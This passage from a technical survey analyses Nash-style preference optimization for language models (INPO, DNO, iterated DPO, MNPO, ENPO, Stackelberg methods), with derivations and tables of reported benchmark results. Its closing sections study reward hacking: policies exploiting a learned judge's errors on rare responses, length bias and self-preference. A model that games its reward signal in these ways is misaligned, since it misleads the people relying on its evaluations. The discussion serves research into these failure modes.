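$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\, \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

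To simplify the notation, define

$$g(y) = \log \pi(y) - \eta\tau \log \mu(y) - (1-\eta\tau) \log \pi_t(y).$$

The updated policy satisfies $g(y) - g(y') = \eta\,[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)]$ for every pair, and a squared loss on this equation would again require win rates. INPO instead samples two responses from $\pi_t$, asks the judge once which is better, and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big)^2\Big],$$

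where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. The target is the same for every pair, however narrow or wide the preference.

A single verdict is enough because each response's opponent is itself a random sample from $\pi_t$. A response $y$ wins its comparison with probability $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ on average, and that is the quantity we need. To check, expand both squares. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on $\pi$, each loss equals

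$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y) - g(y'))^2\big] - 4\eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[g(y)\,\big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\big],$$

so both have the same minimum.

In the running example, A beats B 90% of the time. With $\tau = 0$, $\eta = 1$ and a uniform policy, the average target for $g(A) - g(B)$ is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. The average targets for $g(B) - g(C)$ and $g(C) - g(A)$ are 0.3 and 0.2. No function $g$ can meet all three, because the differences around the cycle must add up to zero and the targets add up to 0.9. The least-squares fit lowers each by 0.3, which gives 0.1, 0 and −0.1, exactly the differences that the multiplicative-weights update requires. The fit discards the cyclic part of the preferences for this round, but the policy then changes, and the next round's pairs lead to a different fit.

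The equivalence requires two independent samples from $\pi_t$. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead generate eight responses per prompt and build the pair around the best one. This gives a clearer contrast, but the comparisons no longer measure how a typical response does against the current policy.

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for the average of the policies but keep the last policy, as trainers usually do. A later proof by Nan and colleagues for online mirror descent supports this choice if the updates are exact and the step size is small. The step sizes used in practice are too large to meet that second condition. In the Llama run of *COMAL*, for example, $\eta$ started at 500, so the target was for every winner's $g$ to exceed the loser's by 250.

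### Online IPO and the self-play gradient

If $\eta\tau = 1$, the previous policy drops out of $g$, and INPO's loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\mu(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\mu(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

The IPO loss originally used a fixed data set. Daniele Calandriello and colleagues (2024) proposed an online version in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They draw pairs of responses from the policy as it trains and treat the sampling distribution as constant when they differentiate the loss.

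The expected gradient then turns out to be a familiar one. The squared log ratios contribute $4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\tfrac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$, because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The verdicts contribute $-\tfrac{4}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac12)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$. Together they give

$$-\frac{4}{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\Big(P(y \succ \pi) - \tfrac12 - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)\Big].$$

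Apart from the factor in front, a descent step on this loss is the same as the policy-gradient step of Munos and colleagues when the policy plays against itself. So the loss trains the policy by self-play in the regularized game, even though it looks like a loss for offline preference fitting. The expected gradient is zero at the equilibrium of that game.

The result depends on fresh samples. If a trainer freezes a batch from $\pi_t$ and trains to the minimum of the same loss, the new policy is the best response to $\pi_t$ in the regularized game. Repeating this step made the policy in the running example swing between C, B and A at $\tau = 0.1$. INPO can reuse a frozen batch more safely because its loss also keeps the new policy near $\pi_t$ when $\eta\tau$ is below 1.

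### Cross-entropy on win-rate differences

Rosset and colleagues start from the same difference equation as REBEL but fit it with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting a probability. Let $d = P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)$ be the difference between the two responses' win rates, and let $\hat d = \big(\rho(y) - \rho(y')\big)/\eta$ be the difference that the network implies. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) minimizes the average of

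$$-\sigma(d)\, \log \sigma(\hat d) - \sigma(-d)\, \log \sigma(-\hat d).$$

The loss is lowest when $\hat d = d$, so the exact solution is again the multiplicative-weights update. The logistic function $\sigma$ only turns a difference into a number between 0 and 1 here, and is unrelated to the Bradley-Terry model. With a uniform policy in the running example, the label for A against B is $\sigma(0.1) = 0.525$, even though A beats B 90% of the time.

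Every loss so far implements either the multiplicative-weights update or its regularized version, but they require different data. The last line is the form of DNO that Rosset and colleagues ran on language models, where $\beta$ scales the log ratios.

| Loss | Quantity the network fits | Target | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | $\rho(y)$ | $\eta\,(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12)$ | Several comparisons per response |
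| REBEL | $\rho(y) - \rho(y')$ | $\eta$ times the win-rate difference | Several comparisons per response |
| INPO | $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ | $\eta/2$ | One comparison per pair |
| Online IPO | Difference in log ratio to $\mu$ | $1/(2\tau)$ | One comparison per fresh pair |
| DNO, theory | $\sigma\big((\rho(y)-\rho(y'))/\eta\big)$ | $\sigma$ of the win-rate difference | Several comparisons per response |
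| DNO, practice | $\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l))\big)$ | 1 | One rating per response |

### How DNO becomes iterated DPO

The practical version avoids estimating win rates. One round works as follows:

1. Sample several responses per prompt from the current policy, five by default, and add one from a stronger model.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, rate all of them against a rubric, with scores from 0 to 6.
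3. Keep pairs whose ratings are far enough apart, usually by at least two points, and call the higher-rated response the winner.
4. Train with the loss $-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$.
5. Use the result as $\pi_t$ in the next round.

Step 4 uses the DPO loss, with the latest policy as the reference. Wu and colleagues consider the procedure essentially the same as iterative DPO. Tsai and colleagues, who ran their own implementation in 2024, agree that it differs in how it selects the pairs.

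The justification for dropping the original labels relies on $\sigma(d)$ being close to 1 when one response is much better. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so $d$ is at most 1 and $\sigma(d)$ is at most 0.73. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply both $d$ and $\hat d$ by a constant $c$, which leaves the exact solution unchanged but makes the label $\sigma(cd)$ and $\beta$ equal to $c/\eta$. For a win-rate difference of 0.5, $c = 10$ gives a label of 0.993. A difference of 0.1 would need $c = 50$ for the same label. According to Tsai and colleagues, a larger $c$ weakens the bound on DNO's error, so Rosset and colleagues discard the pairs that would need a larger $c$.

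With $c = 10$, a label of 0.993 puts the correct solution at $\hat d = 0.5$. If the label is 1 instead, the loss for a single pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The final gap then depends on when training stops and how the pairs constrain one another. Tsai and colleagues note that varying $\beta$ with a fixed rating margin would test the rescaling argument, but they did not run that experiment.

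A larger problem is that the rating gap is used as a proxy for a win-rate difference. In the running example, no two win rates differ by more than 0.1 under a uniform policy, and they are all equal at the Nash policy. A filter on true win-rate differences would remove every pair near the equilibrium, where it is sensible to stop training. But if one response is rated 6 and another 4, that gap can persist however often the policy produces either response, and the pair then stays in the training data.

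Sampling once per round causes a different kind of error. Tsai and colleagues observe that the samples become increasingly off-policy as the network moves. This is harmless in theory, because the exact update uses win rates against $\pi_t$, not the moving policy. In practice, five samples provide little information about responses that $\pi_t$ rarely gives, and if the network shifts probability to those responses, no data in that round can correct it. The bound on DNO's error contains a coefficient for how well the data cover the relevant responses, and this coefficient is not guaranteed to be small for text.

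Finally, DNO's convergence proof covers the mixture of all the policies, while the practical version returns one checkpoint. Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update improves on the last policy:

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

They call this monotonic improvement, but it only compares neighboring rounds, so it doesn't rule out circling.

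### Cycles under iterated DPO

Whether iterated DPO can respond to cyclic preferences depends on where its labels come from. Suppose first that a pairwise judge labels random, unfiltered pairs from the current policy. Each round fits a Bradley-Terry model in which $\beta\rho(y)$ is the score of $y$. Munos and colleagues proved that this fit reproduces every response's average win rate against the policy that produced the data. Responses that beat the current policy therefore gain probability relative to those that lose to it, and training leaves the Nash policy unchanged because its responses all tie with it. Cycles can thus affect training, even though each round's fit assumes there are none.

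But the steps are far too large if each round trains to convergence. Near the equilibrium, the logistic function is nearly linear with slope 1/4, so the fitted score is about $4\,(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12)$. Dividing by $\beta$ makes the round act like multiplicative weights with $\eta = 4/\beta$, which is 40 at the common setting $\beta = 0.1$. At this step size, the distance from the equilibrium in the running example grows more than sixfold per round, compared with 1.3% at $\eta = 1$. From a uniform start, the policy answers A 97% of the time after one round and C 98% of the time after two. Iterative DPO jumped between responses in much the same way in the three-response experiment of *COMAL*. Stopping each round early would only slow the cycling.

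Using ratings removes even this effect. Suppose the annotator always gives A a 6 and gives B and C a 4. A then wins every pair it appears in, in every round, and training pushes the policy toward always answering A. C beats A 70% of the time, but this preference never appears in the labels. The method has become reward maximization with a language model as the reward model.

An annotator that sees all the candidates at once might rate each one relative to the others, so its ratings would again depend partly on the current policy. Tsai and colleagues found a hint of this. In their Llama run, the average rating of GPT-4o's own responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over three rounds, while the ratings of the policy's responses rose. But each round used different prompts, so the later ones may just have been harder. Tsai and colleagues did not test intransitive preferences.

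## Which opponent the policy trains against

A win rate is always measured against an opponent, so every update described so far requires the trainer to choose one. The choice determines which policy the training aims for. It also affects how much information each comparison provides and how many models the trainer has to run.

### The current policy, the reference or a mixture

The current policy is the opponent that requires the fewest resources, because it needs no second network and each sampled response can serve as an opponent for the others. With a KL penalty, the target is the equilibrium of the regularized game. The two sides tie on average, so neither comes to win every comparison, but their responses can become so alike that comparing them provides little information. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a self-play method that contrasts given answers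 with the model's own. The given answers' advantage over the current model's answers vanishes during training, which makes the method unstable, so the paper adds a "historical advantage" term.

If the opponent is always the reference policy $\mu$, the game becomes ordinary reward maximization, with each response's win rate against $\mu$ as its reward. The trainer can generate the opponent's responses once, before training starts. But the trained policy is only a best response to $\mu$, so other policies may beat it easily, and the comparisons become less informative as the policy improves. Suppose two candidate responses beat the reference's response 98% and 99% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the better one beats the other 67% of the time. With one verdict per comparison, telling them apart at two standard errors would take about 30 direct comparisons, or about 1,200 comparisons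 with the reference for each candidate.

Nash-MD's opponent is a geometric mixture of the two policies, in which $\mu$ has weight $\beta$. If a run with constant $\beta$ converges, the final policy is the best reply in the regularized game to its own mixture with $\mu$. For the running example with $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Best opponent's win rate |
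|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current policy) | 0.392 | 0.225 | 0.383 | 51.3% (A) |
| 0.125 | 0.404 | 0.216 | 0.380 | 51.6% (C) |
| 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.190 | 0.345 | 53.6% (C) |
| 1 (reference) | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 55.2% (C) |

A larger $\beta$ makes the final policy more exploitable here, although the increase is small at 0.125. If a positive $\beta$ helps in practice, it is probably because the mixture moves less than the policy does, which should dampen the cycling.

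### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues compared these opponents on the TL;DR data set, where the task is to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, both with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with held-out human judgments at most about 78% of the time, and the reward model about 76%. The policies were smaller networks, each trained for 10,000 steps. They all started from the same supervised model, which also served as $\mu$. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of trained models. The 95% margin of error is at most 2.3 points.

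In the table, "RLHF" is the policy trained on the reward model. The last column gives the payoff in the regularized game, computed with the preference model used in training. The moving-average rows are runs of Nash-EMA-PG, where $\beta$ sets how far back the average reaches.

| Opponent in training | $\beta$ | Win rate against supervised model | Win rate against RLHF | Payoff against RLHF, training model |
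|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% | 0.741 |
| Mixture | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 0.769 |
| Mixture | 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 0.752 |
| Mixture | 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 0.744 |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 0.661 |
| Mixture | 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 0.450 |
| Mixture | 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 0.340 |
| Reference | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% | 0.167 |
| Moving average, last policy | 0.999 | 97.0% | 46.8% | 0.640 |
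| Moving average, averaged weights | 0.999 | 97.7% | 47.7% | 0.617 |
| Moving average, last policy | 0.9995 | 96.1% | 32.0% | 0.531 |
| Moving average, averaged weights | 0.9995 | 98.0% | 51.0% | 0.671 |

The policy with $\beta = 0.125$ beat every other model in the experiment at least 53% of the time, including self-play (59.2%). It is therefore a Condorcet winner among these models, and the equilibrium of the game restricted to them is to always choose it. Self-play beat the averaged-weights policy with $\beta = 0.9995$, which beat RLHF, which in turn beat self-play. But none of these three win rates exceeds 51.2%, so the cycle may be sampling error.

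Zeng and colleagues still cited the 59.8% win rate in 2026. It comes from the best of six values of the mixture weight $\beta$. The neighboring value of 0.25 reached only 51.9%, and the win rate rose again at 0.375. A smooth effect of $\beta$ wouldn't produce that pattern, and the gaps are larger than the sampling error of the judging. Differences between individual training runs probably contribute. The table clearly shows only that the win rate declines above $\beta = 0.5$.

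Training against the fixed reference, the supervised model, did worst, even at beating that reference. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", in which the policy exploits errors of the preference model that appear only against this one opponent. But such a policy should score well under that preference model, and this one had the lowest payoff against the supervised model of all the trained policies, 0.933 compared with 0.981 for self-play. The run therefore failed to maximize its own objective, which fits the other explanation, that comparisons the policy almost always wins give too weak a signal.

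The comparison with RLHF also differs between the training preference model and PaLM 2. Self-play has a payoff of 0.741 against RLHF under the preference model it trained on, but wins only 48.9% of the time when PaLM 2 is the judge. The RLHF policy never trained on that preference model, so using the model for evaluation favors the Nash methods.

In the moving-average run with $\beta = 0.9995$, the averaged weights did far better than the last policy, but with $\beta = 0.999$ there was almost no difference. The first result resembles fictitious play, where the average approaches equilibrium but the latest best response may not.

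Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one method is superior. They used different learned models for RLHF and the Nash methods, and the quality of those models also affects the outcome. They tuned the KL strength once for RLHF (0.05) and once for all the Nash methods together (0.008), and otherwise used shared settings with little tuning. They add that this could explain why their results differ from those of Calandriello and colleagues, who tuned each algorithm separately.

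The best mixture weight also depends on the setup. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) tried five values of $\beta$ with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and selected 0.75, a weight that lost badly to RLHF on TL;DR. They selected for win rate against the starting model, which may favor a large $\beta$ because a large $\beta$ concentrates training on beating that model.

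### Stored checkpoints and several opponents

Another option is to store old checkpoints and sample opponents from them. Fictitious play uses all earlier policies, and mixing in only a few of them loses its guarantee and may make the cycling worse. In the running example with $\eta = 1$, the outward drift near the equilibrium rises from 1.3% to about 2.5% per round if half of the opponent's responses come from the current policy and half from the previous one, because the update uses outdated win rates.

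*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares the two opponents in a card game. Agents trained against the current policy did slightly better in all three tests than agents trained against stored checkpoints (90.1% versus 88.7%, 64.8% versus 61.6%, and 43.5% versus 40.6%). The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit, so games against them waste part of the training budget, though they do offer more variety. It is unclear how far this result applies to language models, where an old checkpoint may still give responses that beat the current policy's on some prompts.

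Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the game to $n$ players. In their general formulation, a judge compares one response with $n-1$ others at once, so each player wins $1/n$ of the time at a symmetric equilibrium. Their method, MNPO, makes this update:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \propto \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P\big(y \succ \pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

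The exponent averages pairwise win rates, which by linearity gives the win rate against a single opponent that picks one of the $n-1$ policies at random. If all players have the same policy, as the symmetry of the game suggests, the formula reduces to multiplicative weights in self-play. Extra players therefore make a difference only if their policies differ.

In practice, MNPO uses the model's own recent checkpoints as the other players. But its algorithm draws both responses of each pair from the current policy, and the checkpoints enter only through the loss:

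$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_{j} \lambda_j \log \frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)} - \text{target}\right)^2.$$

This is the squared-error version, and the weights $\lambda_j$ set how closely the new policy follows each checkpoint. The checkpoints act as additional reference policies rather than opponents. Counting the same way, Wu and colleagues list INPO as a three-player method because its loss contains both the previous policy and $\mu$.

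Old policies have a milder effect when used as references than when used as opponents. In the running example, if the opponent is the current policy but the update starts from the geometric mean of the last two policies, the policy still spirals away from the equilibrium, but its outward drift falls from 1.3% to about 0.2% per round. Each checkpoint requires one extra pass over every training pair and no additional sampling.

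Gemma-2-9B trained with MNPO, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, reached a length-controlled win rate of 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.1% for INPO, and 52.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 48.0%. The AlpacaEval difference is within sampling error, and the Arena-Hard difference is only slightly larger than the expected error on 500 prompts. Wu and colleagues also searched over checkpoint weights and step sizes for MNPO, but ran INPO with the settings from its own paper. GPT-5 scored only 41.4% on the same Arena-Hard evaluation, so the scores from that evaluation are hard to interpret. The preference labels came from a reward model that ranks the responses to each prompt. A ranking contains no cycles, so the experiment can't show an advantage on cyclic preferences.

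### An opponent that explores

Self-play collects comparisons only on responses that the current policy tends to give. Nan and colleagues add a second policy, the explorer, whose task is to produce responses on which the data are thin. One round of their method, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), has three steps:

1. Sample pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and add them to the pairs from previous rounds. Estimate the win rate of every stored response by comparing it with fresh responses from the current policy.
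2. Fit the next policy to the mirror-descent update on these pairs. An extra term rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the current policy's own recent responses, which keeps the two close together.
3. Choose a new explorer. Look for a policy whose responses leave the most room for disagreement between the new policy and some alternative that the collected pairs don't rule out.

The third step measures disagreement in log-probabilities. If an alternative policy agrees with the new one on all the stored pairs but differs sharply on some other response, the data can't show which policy is right. The explorer then samples that response so the next round can determine this. The explorer affects which responses the trainer evaluates, but the win rates are still measured against the current policy.

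Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's total regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, without the factor exponential in $1/\tau$ that ordinary INPO can't avoid in their worst case. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains nearly every mirror-descent update, and it requires on the order of $t^3$ samples in round $t$, or about a million in round 100. A variant, BENPO, lowers the regret to order $\log T$ but must solve a full minimax problem every round.

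DENPO is a simplified version of the method for language models. It takes a few gradient steps per round and replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less compute but isn't covered by the proof. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with each configuration repeated three times and the step size varied. The table gives average length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and average win rates on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o-mini.

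| $\eta$ | $\tau$ | AlpacaEval, INPO | AlpacaEval, DENPO | Arena-Hard, INPO | Arena-Hard, DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

The starting model scored 28.6% and 36.4% on the two benchmarks. At the default step size, INPO was slightly ahead of DENPO on both, and also on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. DENPO did better at larger step sizes, where INPO fell below the starting model. With each method at its best setting, DENPO led by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, and 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, the scores were 7.04 and 6.99 out of 10.

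This is good evidence that DENPO tolerates large steps, but weaker evidence for exploration. The extra term in step 2 is meant to stabilize training and could account for much of the difference. The methods also build their training pairs differently. INPO samples eight responses per prompt and keeps the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest reward margins, while DENPO samples two responses and trains on every prompt. The theorem requires a step size of about $2\tau$, or 0.005 at the default setting, and even the smallest step in the table is more than 20,000 times larger. The feedback again came from a reward model.

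### A follower that sees the response

In all the methods above, the opponent writes its response without seeing the policy's. Pásztor and colleagues instead use a Stackelberg game, named after an economic model in which one firm moves first. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower reads the answer and tries to beat it. The leader maximizes its win rate against the best such follower.

In the running example without KL penalties, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader should always answer A, which guarantees 0.3, the most any single response can guarantee. Randomizing doesn't help, because the follower sees the actual response. The leader's best policy is therefore not a Nash policy.

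The follower's best reply to a response doesn't depend on how often the leader gives that response. Once the follower has learned its replies, each response therefore has a fixed value, its worst-case win rate, and the leader's problem is ordinary reward maximization. These values are scalar rewards, although they come from pairwise comparisons and, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, don't depend on how often each pair appears in the data. With penalties of $\tau = 0.1$ for both players and a uniform reference, the leader answers A 65% of the time, and C beats the leader's policy 60% of the time. The best opponent of the regularized Nash policy wins only 51.3% of the time.

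The design's advantage is that users can keep the follower after training and use it to revise answers. Pásztor and colleagues consider three equally common groups of users whose majority preferences form a cycle. For a user whose favorite is A, a Nash policy that gives each of the three responses equally often has a 56% chance of producing A within two attempts and a 70% chance within three. If the leader also starts at random and the follower then revises repeatedly, the chance is 67% after two responses and 100% after three, because each revision moves one step around the cycle.

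One network can play both roles. As the follower, it receives the prompt, the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. The follower's updates are larger than the leader's so it can keep up with changes in the leader's answers. This setup requires a second generation with a longer input.

In the experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a preference model fitted to human ratings compared the responses. The leader tied with Nash-MD-PG (50.3%), and both beat a policy trained with RLOO about 61% of the time. The follower's revisions beat the leader's answers 60.5% of the time and Nash-MD-PG's answers 59.4% of the time, but they require generating two responses. Prompting alone doesn't have this effect. When Nash-MD-PG and the RLOO policy were given the same instruction to improve their own answers, their revisions won only 49.3% and 40.3% of the time. So the follower's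 training helps with revision, but the leader's first answers were no better than those from training against a mixture.

Other leader-follower designs use a different kind of model as the follower. In STA-RLHF, which Cai and colleagues describe, the language model leads and a reward model follows.

### Guarantees and heuristics

ENPO's proof allows for win rates estimated from sampled verdicts. The other guarantees in the table assume exact win rates and a separate probability for every response.

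| Opponent | Proven result | Version used on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Last policy reaches the regularized equilibrium if steps are small | Much larger steps |
| Fixed reference | Policy reaches the best response to $\mu$, which is generally not an equilibrium | Same target |
| Geometric mixture | Last policy reaches the regularized equilibrium if $\beta$ shrinks | Constant $\beta$ |
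| Moving average of weights | None | Heuristic |
| Stored checkpoints | Average policy reaches the equilibrium if each policy is a best response to all earlier ones | A few checkpoints, heuristic |
| Several past policies (MNPO) | Each round's loss has the intended update as its only minimum; convergence of the average is claimed by analogy with earlier work | Heuristic |
| Explorer (ENPO) | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ without exponential dependence on $1/\tau$ | DENPO, heuristic |
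| Follower | Average policies reach the Stackelberg equilibrium, which can differ from the Nash equilibrium | One shared network, last policy |

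## Preference models and how training exploits their errors

The convergence proofs take the preference probabilities as given. In practice, a judge, often a small network, estimates these probabilities, so the policy also learns from the judge's errors. If the judge overrates a response, that response wins its comparisons and training makes it more common, whether or not people like it.

### Building a preference model

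PairRM, the judge that Wu and colleagues used for SPPO, is a pairwise classifier. It takes the prompt and both responses as a single text input, and a final layer predicts which response is better. Munos and colleagues trained a language model in much the same way, but its input also included a written instruction to answer 1 or 2. A trainer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to pick the better response, without training it for the task.

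None of these judges is automatically antisymmetric. A language model processes the second response with the first in view but not the reverse, so swapping them can change the verdict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, report that classifiers' outputs remain highly asymmetric even after training on randomly ordered pairs. Averaging over both orders, as described earlier, restores antisymmetry:

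$$P(y \succ y') = \tfrac12\big[\,p(y, y') + 1 - p(y', y)\,\big],$$

where $p(y, y')$ is the judge's probability that the response it reads first is better. If $p(y,y') = 0.8$ and $p(y',y) = 0.4$, the average gives $y$ a 70% chance and $y'$ a 30% chance.

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues is antisymmetric by design. A network reads each response separately, along with the prompt, and returns a vector. In the smallest version the vector has two numbers, and responses with vectors $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ get the log-odds

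$$s(y \succ y') = a\,b' - b\,a', \qquad P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s(y \succ y')\big).$$

Swapping the responses flips the sign, and comparing a response with itself gives zero, which means even odds. If $b = 1$ for every response, the formula reduces to $a - a'$, the Bradley-Terry model with $a$ as the score.

The formula can also represent cycles. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. Each response therefore beats those that lie up to half a turn counterclockwise from it, and three vectors spread around a circle form a cycle. These vectors reproduce the running example exactly:

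| Response | Vector | Contest | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | A over B | 2.197 | 0.9 |
| B | (0, 2.197) | B over C | 1.386 | 0.8 |
| C | (−0.631, −0.847) | C over A | 0.847 | 0.7 |

Two numbers per response cannot represent a cycle among A, B and C if a fourth response beats all three. A, B and C would have to lie within the same half-turn, where their angles put them in a fixed order and rule out a cycle. Larger models use several pairs of numbers per response and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that $k$ pairs are enough for any preferences among $k$ responses, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows that any fixed number of pairs fails in some cases.

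The model also takes less compute to run than a pairwise classifier, because it processes each of $K$ responses once rather than every pair. Zhang and colleagues report that it predicts artificial cyclic preferences with near-perfect accuracy, while a Bradley-Terry model does no better than chance.

### Comparisons derived from scores

Many experiments with "general preference" methods, including those with MNPO, ENPO and Direct Nash Optimization, take their labels from scores, so the preferences can't form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is then to always choose the highest-scoring response. These experiments test how well self-play optimizes, but not how it handles preferences that scores can't represent.

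PairRM can represent cyclic preferences but seldom produces them. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) fitted the closest Bradley-Terry model to PairRM's judgments of machine-written summaries. The fitted model differed from PairRM by an average of 3.1 percentage points per pair, and 1.4% of triples were cyclic. Experiments with PairRM, too, therefore mostly test the optimizer.

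### The equilibrium of a wrong preference model

Let $\hat P$ be the learned preference model, $P$ the raters' actual preferences and $\hat\pi$ a Nash policy for $\hat P$. No opponent beats $\hat\pi$ more than half the time under $\hat P$, so for every opponent $\pi'$

$$P(\pi' \succ \hat\pi) \le \tfrac12 + \big[P(\pi' \succ \hat\pi) - \hat P(\pi' \succ \hat\pi)\big].$$

If $\hat P$ is within 0.05 of the truth on every pair, no opponent can beat $\hat\pi$ more than 55% of the time with real raters, so small errors everywhere are fairly harmless. But accuracy on held-out data doesn't guarantee small errors everywhere, because it is an average over the kinds of responses in the data set. The bound depends on errors in comparisons that involve $\hat\pi$'s own responses, and training may have led $\hat\pi$ to often give responses that are rare in the data set.

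Suppose the reference policy's usual responses all tie with one another. It also gives an odd response, D, once in 1,000 samples, and raters prefer D to a usual response only 10% of the time. No training pair contains D, and the preference model wrongly predicts that D wins 60% of the time. This error would barely change the model's test score on pairs from the reference policy, since only about one pair in 500 includes D. But the Nash policy of the learned game always answers D, so raters prefer the reference policy to it about 90% of the time.

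*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking in general as this kind of distribution shift, in which optimization queries the proxy where the preference data barely constrain it. Self-play makes the problem harder to notice because a policy that always answers D still wins half its comparisons with itself.

### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias mainly makes training noisier. The policy can't exploit it because the trainer decides which response the judge reads first. Suppose the judge adds 0.1 to the first response's chance of winning, and the trainer always puts the response being scored first. The scored responses' average win rate in self-play is then 0.6 instead of 0.5. A constant like this doesn't change the expected policy-gradient step, but it would give a regression like SPPO's the impossible target of making every sampled response more likely.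 Random ordering removes the constant on average, and averaging the judge's results over both orders removes it from each pair.

Length bias is more dangerous because the policy controls how much it writes. If the judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, every answer loses to a longer one, and the Nash policy always writes as much as it can. Showing the judge the answers in both orders doesn't help, since a preference for length is already antisymmetric.

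Chen and colleagues report average answer lengths and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral-7B after one and three rounds of training with PairRM as the judge. The starting model's answers averaged 1,676 characters, and its win rate was 17.1%.

| Loss | Length, round 1 | Length, round 3 | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 1,723 | 2,189 | 23.8% | 22.3% |
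| Iterative IPO | 1,693 | 2,760 | 23.8% | 20.1% |
| SPPO | 1,855 | 2,163 | 24.8% | 28.5% |

All three policies wrote longer answers, but the answers from iterative IPO grew about twice as much as those from the other two, so the judge can't be the only cause of the added length. Iterative DPO scored between 7.0 and 7.1 on MT-Bench throughout, below the starting model's 7.5.

The length-controlled win rate corrects for length only in evaluation. To correct the training signal, a trainer could subtract from the judge's log-odds an amount proportional to the difference in length between the two answers. This keeps the game symmetric, but it penalizes answers that need the extra length.

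Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to favor text that resembles its own. It matters most when the judge also writes some of the candidates, as GPT-4 did in the original experiments with Direct Nash Optimization. With this bias, GPT-4 would label too many of its own answers as winners, and the policy would learn GPT-4's style along with its strengths. An evaluation with a related judge could then count that style as quality.

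If the policy judges its own outputs, its biases and its outputs can reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues include figures for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on its own ratings. Over three rounds, its average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, while its raw win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Without a length-controlled win rate, we can't tell how much of the gain came from longer answers.

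### Measured over-optimization

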